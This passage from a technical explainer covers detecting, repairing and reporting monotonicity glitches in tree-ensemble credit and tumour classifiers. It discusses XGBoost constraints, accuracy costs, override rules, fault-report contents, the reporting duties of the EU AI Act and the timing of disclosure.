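Naik and colleagues used XCount to test whether this penalty makes models less sensitive. They trained 24 models on census data, with trees of depth 3 or 4, ensembles of 20, 30 or 40 trees, and α set to 0, 1, 5 or 10. For each of 13 features, they counted the boxes where changing only that feature could change the output by more than 0.5. Models with different thresholds have different boxes, so for each comparison the researchers divided the input space using the thresholds of all four models.

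The number of sensitive boxes fell as the penalty rose. Naik and colleagues plot each count as a fraction of the count without a penalty but give no percentages. Accuracy hardly changed, and for 40 trees of depth 4 it was 85.9% at every level of α.

Accuracy is a poor measure of lost performance here, though. The models' precision and recall imply that only about 16% of the cases were positive, so a model that labelled everyone negative would be about 84% accurate. A better measure is the share of positive cases that the 40-tree models found, which fell only slightly, from 25.4% to 24.5%.

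Repaired faults also don't explain all of the drop in the counts. The 13 features include education and weekly working hours, which ought to affect a prediction of income. The penalty also shrinks leaf values in general, so fewer score differences can exceed 0.5 even if the surface keeps its shape.

### Training under a rule

The bank knows that a higher income should never lower the score, so it can impose this rule during training. XGBoost's *Monotonic Constraints* explains how to do this with one extra setting. Inside a tree learner, a constraint that the score must rise with income works roughly like this:

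1. For each possible split on income, the learner calculates the values of the two new leaves.
2. If the higher-income leaf has the lower value, the learner rejects the split or gives both leaves the same value.
3. If the order is right, the learner sets limits for all later splits. With leaves of 0.3 and 0.6, it can use the midpoint, so nothing on the lower-income side may exceed 0.45 and nothing on the other side may fall below it.
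4. Later splits must respect these limits, even if they use other features.

Without the limits, a later split on debts could give some low-income applicants a higher value than high-income applicants with the same debts.

Each tree's output then rises or stays level as income rises, and so does their sum. A glitch needs both a rise and a fall, so income can't have one, whatever the applicant's other features are. In the loan model, the learner would reject the tree that contributes 0.20 up to $50,000 and 0.12 above that. If the scores on either side of the strip stayed at 0.84 and 0.85, the scores inside it would have to lie between them. The surface can still jump upwards, and other features can still have glitches.

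The midpoint limit is stricter than necessary, as Auguste, Smirnov and Malory (2020), in *A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees*, point out. Applied to incomes and debts, their example looks like this:

| | Lower income | Higher income |
|---|---|---|
| Light debts | True value 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Heavy debts | Lower | 0.5 |

The midpoint method limits the lower-income, light-debt group to 0.45. The faster of the two proposed methods raises that limit to 0.5, the lowest value on the higher-income side. The slower one compares only groups with the same debts, so the limit is 0.8 and the group can have its true value of 0.7. On census data, the best proposed method reduced training loss by up to 1% early on compared with the method LightGBM then used, but the advantage later shrank to about 0.1%.

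A monotonicity constraint doesn't cover missing values because they can't be ranked against other values, so a missing repayment status could still lower the predicted risk in Hall's constrained credit model.

A model can also get around a monotonicity constraint through related features. In *Monotone models*, a GitHub discussion, Garve asked for such constraints in InterpretML, a package whose models add up one curve per feature and some terms for pairs of features. Rich Caruana, one of the developers, replied that if the data contain two copies of a feature and only one is constrained, the model can use the other to undo the constraint.

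Suppose the bank records both current income and income from the last tax return, which are nearly always equal. Crossing $50,000 might add 0.10 through current income, which is constrained, and subtract 0.18 through tax-return income, which is not. A test that changes only current income finds a rise, but a real applicant crosses both thresholds and loses 0.08. Deleting a feature has the same weakness, since a model without sex as an input may still use an occupation that mostly women have.

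InterpretML's documentation page *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* therefore recommends training without constraints and correcting the curve afterwards. The correction replaces values in the wrong order with their weighted average. If 500 training applicants earn up to $50,000 and four are in the strip, the scores of 0.84 and 0.76 both become (500 × 0.84 + 4 × 0.76)/504, or about 0.839. This doesn't correct the terms for pairs of features, so the developer has to remove any that include income. Caruana agreed that constraints during training are the best solution if every feature must be monotone.

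### When the true relation is not monotone

XGBoost's documentation includes an example in which the true output rises with a feature x but also goes up and down in waves:

5x + sin(10πx), with x between 0 and 1

The output rises by 5 overall but falls by about 1.5 within each of the five waves. An unconstrained model follows the waves, while a constrained model keeps the general rise but flattens the waves because its output can't fall.

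The same flattening can hide a serious error. Suppose the true risk of an illness is 30% for underweight people, 10% for people of normal weight and 30% for overweight people, and that these groups make up 10%, 60% and 30% of the population. If the predicted risk may never fall as weight rises, the model's best fit gives the first two groups their average risk, about 13%. The model passes every monotonicity test but underestimates the risk for underweight people by more than half.

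In the discussion that Garve started, another participant suggests a compromise for curves with a single peak, which is to let the curve only rise before the peak and only fall after it. For the illness, the curve would fall to its lowest point and then rise. This removes narrow spikes but keeps the real turn. Chandra and colleagues leave open the general question of how to design glitch-free models.

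### The cost in accuracy

*What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025) compared constrained and unconstrained models on five public credit data sets, using the packages XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost. The main measure was AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better.

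The table gives relative changes. These are averaged over the three packages, except in the last column, for which Koklev deliberately reversed every constraint and used only XGBoost. The Polish figure in that column follows from Koklev's average of 8.6%.

| Data set | Training cases | Constrained features | Loss of AUC | Rise in Brier score | Loss of AUC with reversed constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
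| Lending Club loans | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 9.7% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 21.2% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.7% | 5.6% |
| Polish bankruptcies | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 12.9% | About 4% |
| German credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 0.9% | 2.5% |

A loss of 1.1% would lower an AUC of 0.780 to about 0.771. Koklev suggests that constraints lower AUC only slightly when data are plentiful, and more when there are many constraints relative to the amount of data. Five data sets are too few to establish this, and the German test set has only 300 cases, so the small losses on it could be due to chance.

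Another possible explanation for the Polish result is that many of the 41 rules are wrong. Reversing the constraints there reduced performance only 1.6 times as much as imposing the supposedly correct ones, compared with about 100 times as much on Give Me Some Credit. Koklev instead concludes that constraints in either direction hurt performance on the Polish data. Koklev advises constraining only features with a clear direction and leaving out those such as age, whose effect is often U-shaped.

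These measurements don't include the benefit of removing narrow faults, which affect too few test cases to change the AUC much. There is less evidence on the drawbacks of other ways of making models smoother, apart from the 1% loss of accuracy in the guard models trained on paraphrases.

### Overrides and anomaly checks

A bank can also correct a model's output with hand-written rules, which Hall and Burt call model assertions. One of their example rules checks for large prepayments when a model predicts that a wealthy customer will default. Such a rule could help with the fault Hall found, where very large payments did little to reduce the predicted risk.

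But an override can create a jump at its edge. Suppose the bank caps the probability of default at 0.10 for customers whose latest payment is at least their credit limit. A customer with a limit of 40,000 Taiwan dollars might score 0.59 after paying 39,999 and 0.10 after paying 40,000. The last dollar lowers the score by 0.49, and customers can exploit this by borrowing the money for a single payment. The bank could avoid the jump by phasing in the reduction between payments of 20,000 and 40,000, so that each extra dollar lowers the score by about 0.00002.

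An override can also replace one glitch with another. If the bank gives everyone in the income strip a score of 0.90, scores for applicants with light debts spike upward, from 0.84 below the strip to 0.90 inside it, then fall to 0.85 above it. Applicants with heavy debts score 0.74, 0.90 and 0.75 in the same three ranges, so they now get loans only inside the strip.

A safer override gives each applicant the highest score the model would give them at any income up to their own. Applicants in the strip then score 0.84 with light debts and 0.74 with heavy debts, and the score can never fall as income rises. But a false upward spike at $20,000 would also raise the scores of applicants with higher incomes.

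Anomaly checks flag unusual inputs or predictions while the model is in use. Hall and Burt list several, including limits on input values and isolation forests, which make random splits and flag cases that take only a few splits to separate from the rest. A limit on input values would catch a debt ratio of −999. Neither check would catch the income strip, because $50,200 is an ordinary income.

Another of their suggestions, comparing each score with that of a simple benchmark model, could catch the strip if the benchmark gives about 0.84 there. But the two models will also disagree for harmless reasons. If the comparison flags 2% of a million applications a year, loan officers have to review 20,000 cases, at most 1,000 of them from the strip.

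### Searching again after a repair

Retraining can change the response surface anywhere, so a model that classifies the old counterexamples correctly may have new faults. The clearest evidence comes from an early experiment in which Kantchelian and colleagues tried to make a tree ensemble that distinguishes handwritten 2s from 6s robust to changes in a few pixels. Before adding each tree, they altered up to 28 pixels in every training image to push its score towards the wrong label, then trained the new tree on both the original and altered images. The 1,000 rounds produced more than 11 million altered images.

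The repaired model needed deeper trees, and its test error barely changed, falling from five of 1,990 images (0.25%) to four (0.20%). The model became harder to fool by changing a few pixels. But much smaller changes than before were enough to fool it when Kantchelian and colleagues measured the total change across all pixels, or the largest change to any one pixel.

The repaired model's new weakness is real, because the changes the solver found do fool the model, and a longer search could only find smaller ones. The improvement against changes to a few pixels is less certain, because the solver didn't finish its search and may have missed an easier way to fool the model.

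After a repair, a tester should repeat the whole search, including for kinds of faults that the original model didn't have. *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) repeats the search for monotonicity violations during training. In each round, a verifier looks for the worst violations relative to each training case, and the program adds them to the training data.

Nobody knows the true labels of these invented inputs, so in classification the method gives each one the label of the training case it came from. If that label is wrong, the repair spreads the error to more points. The search also covers only violations that involve a training case, so the finished network may still break the rule between two inputs outside the training data.

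## What should a report of such a fault contain, and who should receive it?

A developer who receives a fault report has to reproduce the fault, judge how serious it is, repair it and then search again. A complaint that "the loan model behaves oddly around $50,000" is too vague for any of this. A usable report contains eight things:

1. The exact inputs and scores, with every feature, in a file that a program can read. Rounding can hide a fault. An income of $50,000.30 falls inside the loan model's strip, but $50,000 does not.
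2. The version of the model and of its preprocessing, which is the code that turns raw records into features. Without that code, a developer can't see how a blank debt field becomes −999.
3. The rule that the scores break, and who vouches for it.
4. How close the inputs lie to real data, including the nearest training case and any impossible values.
5. The search method and its budget: the program, its settings, the region it covered and its time limit.
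6. How many cases the tester tried and how many faults turned up. One bad score in 50 random tries suggests a wider problem than one in 50 million.
7. The severity: which decisions change, how many people that affects and whether anyone could exploit it.
8. The result after repair, meaning the new scores for the same inputs and the outcome of a fresh search.

### The tumour glitch as a report

The table fills in this template for the breast-cancer glitch that Chandra and colleagues found.

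| Item | Published | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and scores | 22 feature values for each of the three inputs; scores of 0.7999, 0.2945 and 0.7126 | The thresholds where the score changes |
| Model and preprocessing | XGBoost, a public data set and notebook, apparently 60 trees of depth 3 | The model file, package version, random seed and any preprocessing |
| Rule | More dents in the cell outlines usually make cancer more likely; three oncologists confirmed the anomaly | The oncologists' names and what they were asked |
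| Closeness to real data | Nothing | The nearest patient, and a warning that some values are impossible |
| Search | The program Vikriti, with a limit of 5,000 seconds for the main searches | Which search found this glitch, and on what computer |
| Cases tried | 22 features searched, with glitches in 11 | How many glitches the team looked at before choosing this one |
| Severity | The label goes from malignant to benign and back | How many patients it could affect, and whether any clinic uses the model |
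| After repair | Nothing | Whether a monotonicity constraint removes the glitch, and at what cost |

The most serious omission is the model file. Without it, a reader would have to retrain the model from the notebook to score the inputs again, and a different seed or package version could move the glitch or remove it.

Some of the published details also conflict. The main text says 31 other features stayed fixed, but the table of inputs lists only 21 others. The paper's list of models gives 22 features in total, so the table probably includes every feature the trees use, and the 31 may be a miscount.

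The search can be partly traced. Vikriti searched what seems to be the same model for any glitch above magnitude 0.001 and, after 2.79 seconds, returned one in a feature labelled f7. If the labels count from zero in the column order of the public data file, f7 is the feature in the tumour glitch.

The missing thresholds affect the magnitude, which is about 130 for the published inputs. If the band of low scores is only 0.002 wide, three inputs chosen at its edges would give about 209. For a tree ensemble, a report should therefore state where the faulty region begins and ends, as well as points inside and outside it.

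### Reporting a clean result

Testers should report searches that found nothing, and the wording should reflect how the search ended. The first two sentences below describe real searches by Chandra and colleagues. The third is invented, because their random tests found monotonicity violations in all ten models they sampled.

| Outcome | Sentence that the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| Proof | "Vikriti proved that the robust breast-cancer model has no label-flipping glitch above magnitude 0.001 in any feature except f9, with features scaled from 0 to 1." |
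| Time-out | "Vikriti searched the robust 'binary' model for 5,000 seconds and neither found a glitch above magnitude 0.001 nor ruled one out." |
| Random search without failures | "We drew 10,000 applicants at random from last year's applications and raised each one's income by $1,000. No score fell. With 95% confidence, this change lowers the score of at most 0.03% of such applicants." |

The sentence about the proof names the model, the features, the kind of fault and the magnitude because the proof holds only for those. The full report should also give the versions of Vikriti and the solver, since a bug in either could invalidate the proof.

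After the time-out, "we found no glitches" would have been true but badly misleading, because later searches of single features found glitches in 254 of them in that model. If the solver also computed an upper limit, the report should include it, as in "The largest glitch found has magnitude 0.10, and none above 0.15 exists."

A report of a random search has to say where the inputs came from and how many there were. The standard "binary" model broke monotonicity on 61 of 10,000 random inputs, or 0.61%. A tester who had drawn only 100 inputs would have had a 54% chance of seeing no violations. That tester could correctly have reported, with 95% confidence, that the model breaks monotonicity on at most 3% of such inputs, but would have been wrong to report that the model is monotone.

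### Where a report can go

In a US bank, a fault naturally belongs in the validation report, which reviewers write for the people who build, use and oversee a model. Under the current guidance, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), sound validation identifies a model's errors and limitations, clarifies how to use it, and assesses whether it needs correction. Validation normally comes before first use. If a bank has to use a model before validating it, the bank should explain the model's limitations to the relevant people and consider restricting its use.

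The guidance also recommends that reviewers be independent enough to be objective and have enough standing to get a model changed. The report should therefore go to the model's developer and to someone who can stop or alter the model. If a vendor supplied the model, the vendor should also receive the report, because the bank may not have the code or data.

The guidance doesn't prescribe a format, and a bank could follow it without recording any counterexamples. It is also not enforceable, although supervisors can still act on violations of law or unsafe practices caused by poor model risk management. The OCC withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models at the same time. The OCC said the regulators planned to request information on model risk management, particularly on banks' use of AI.

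A **model card** is a short document published with a model. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2019) proposed the format, with sections on intended use, test data, performance for different groups, and caveats. A **system card** covers a whole product, and developers of large language models often publish one with a major release. Known faults belong among the caveats, but many cards include little about them. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang et al., 2024) examined 32,111 cards on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and found that developers filled in the sections on limitations and evaluation much less often than the one on training. Cards also only carry information from developers to users, so an outsider who finds a fault needs another way to report it.

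**Vulnerability databases.** The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list gives each publicly known security flaw in a product its own number. Each record names the product, the affected versions and the type of problem, and links to a public reference. Software companies rely heavily on the list, which gained about 40,000 records in 2024. It is better suited to a security flaw in a widely used package than to a fault in one bank's private model.

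The AI Incident Database collects cases in which an AI system harmed someone or nearly did, so a solver's counterexample would not normally qualify by itself. The AI Vulnerability Database accepts a wider range of failures, including poor performance. An ordinary bug in a training package should go to the package's maintainers. For example, Sharma and Wehrheim found monotonicity violations in two LightGBM models that were supposed to be monotone, and other users of the package could have had the same problem.

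*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI, including large language models. It also proposes that developers open reporting programmes to outsiders and promise not to sue researchers who follow the rules. Since a flaw in one company's model often exists in others, it also recommends a shared system for passing a report to everyone affected. Developers have no general duty to adopt these recommendations. The recommendations don't cover a specialised loan or tumour classifier, but a tester could use a similar form for one and add the faulty input's distance from real data and the search budget.

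### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include classifiers that assess individuals' creditworthiness and many that serve as medical devices. Article 15 requires these systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" (quoted from artificialintelligenceact.eu). These errors may arise within the system or in its environment, and the provider (the company that develops the system or has it developed) must take technical and organisational measures against them. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the systems also need protection against adversarial examples.

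The article doesn't define an inconsistency or set a limit on how many a system may have. A glitch probably counts as one, but a provider would not necessarily be breaking the law if a solver found a tiny glitch far from any real case. A regulator would be more likely to ask what the provider did to look for such faults and what it did about those it found. A report with the eight items above would help answer both.

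These rules do not apply yet because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment to the Act, postponed them. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Article 15 will apply to credit-scoring systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028.

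Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, though providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption could discourage repairs, because if retraining a model under a monotonicity constraint counts as a significant change, fixing a fault that way would bring an older system under the full rules.

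Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the national authority of the country where they happened. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the consequences in the table. The time limits, taken from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, run from the day the provider, or in some cases the system's user, learns of the incident.

| Consequence | Report within |
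|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU law that harms people in several countries | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

These are outer limits, and the provider must report as soon as it establishes that the system probably caused the incident. It may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, but until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. A developer should therefore save a copy of the faulty model before retraining it.

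A fault on the response surface becomes an incident only when it has consequences. The loan model's income strip leads the bank to refuse some applicants a loan, which would rarely amount to serious harm. The effect of sex could be reportable if it led the bank to refuse a real applicant, because that refusal may break EU discrimination law.

Article 73 requires the provider of a credit-scoring system to report only breaches of fundamental rights if other EU rules already impose equivalent reporting duties on it. The same limit applies to medical devices, so a provider would normally report a death or injury caused by a tumour classifier through the separate system for devices.

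Sources disagree about when Article 73 takes effect. The website that reproduces the Act gives 2 August 2026, while *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the two later dates. The amendment postpones only the first three sections of Chapter III, which don't include Article 73, so the earlier date is formally correct. But those sections contain the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, and Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so in practice the duty seems to start on the later dates. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* is consistent with this, since it doesn't list incident reports among the duties enforceable from August 2026.

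The Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template in September 2025. It had not published the final guidance as of summer 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

### When to publish

Publishing a fault warns the people it affects, but it also shows others how to exploit it. Testers can publish all the details immediately, publish them after a delay, or tell only the developer.

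**Full disclosure** lets people protect themselves. An applicant who earns $50,200 could apply to another bank, and a clinic could get a second opinion on borderline samples. It also lets other researchers check the finding and gives the developer a reason to act quickly. Secrecy achieves little if the model file is public, because anyone who has it can run the same search. If the f7 result is the tumour glitch, Vikriti found it in less than three seconds. A developer also can't recall copies that people have already downloaded, so a private report would not reach everyone who uses the model.

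**Telling only the developer** is safest when a fault is easy to exploit and hard to repair. It may also be enough for a model that nobody uses yet. But the developer can ignore the report, and the people affected may never learn why they got a wrong decision. A bank, for example, has little incentive to announce that it refused a thousand applicants by mistake.

Delayed disclosure is common in software security. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, generally gives companies 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. Since 2025, it has also named the affected product soon after each report, without explaining the flaw. A fixed date pressures the developer to act but leaves time for a repair. Fixing a classifier may take longer than fixing ordinary software if the developer has to collect new data, retrain the model and repeat an exact search.

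The best choice depends on what the delay would cost and what publication would make possible. Take the loan model's two costliest faults, and suppose that publishing the blank debt field would lead 2,000 more people to exploit it before the bank could fix it:

| Fault | Harm during a 90-day delay | Extra harm from publishing at once |
|---|---|---|
| Income strip | About 207 refusals of people who would have repaid | Almost none |
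| Blank debt field | About 25 bad loans, costing $12,500 | 2,000 bad loans, costing $1 million |

The tester should publish the strip immediately, or as soon as the bank has had a few days to check it. The tester should wait to publish the blank field until the bank has changed its form, which might take only days. A fixed 90-day delay would be too long for the strip and probably longer than necessary for the blank field.

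If a fault endangers people, the classifier's users should hear about it at once, even if the exact inputs stay private for longer. Hospitals using a faulty tumour classifier, for example, can review borderline cases without knowing the thresholds, and nobody has an obvious reason to exploit the fault. An agreement to delay publication doesn't suspend the provider's legal duties. Once Article 73 applies, a provider that learns of a reportable incident on the first day of a 90-day delay will still have at most 15 days to tell the authorities.

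Even full disclosure should not expose the people in the data. Many searches start from a real customer's or patient's record, so the exact inputs may be that person's data. With a tree ensemble, the tester can replace them with other values from the same boxes, which have exactly the same scores. With a neural network, the tester has to change the values slightly, rescore them and confirm that the fault remains.
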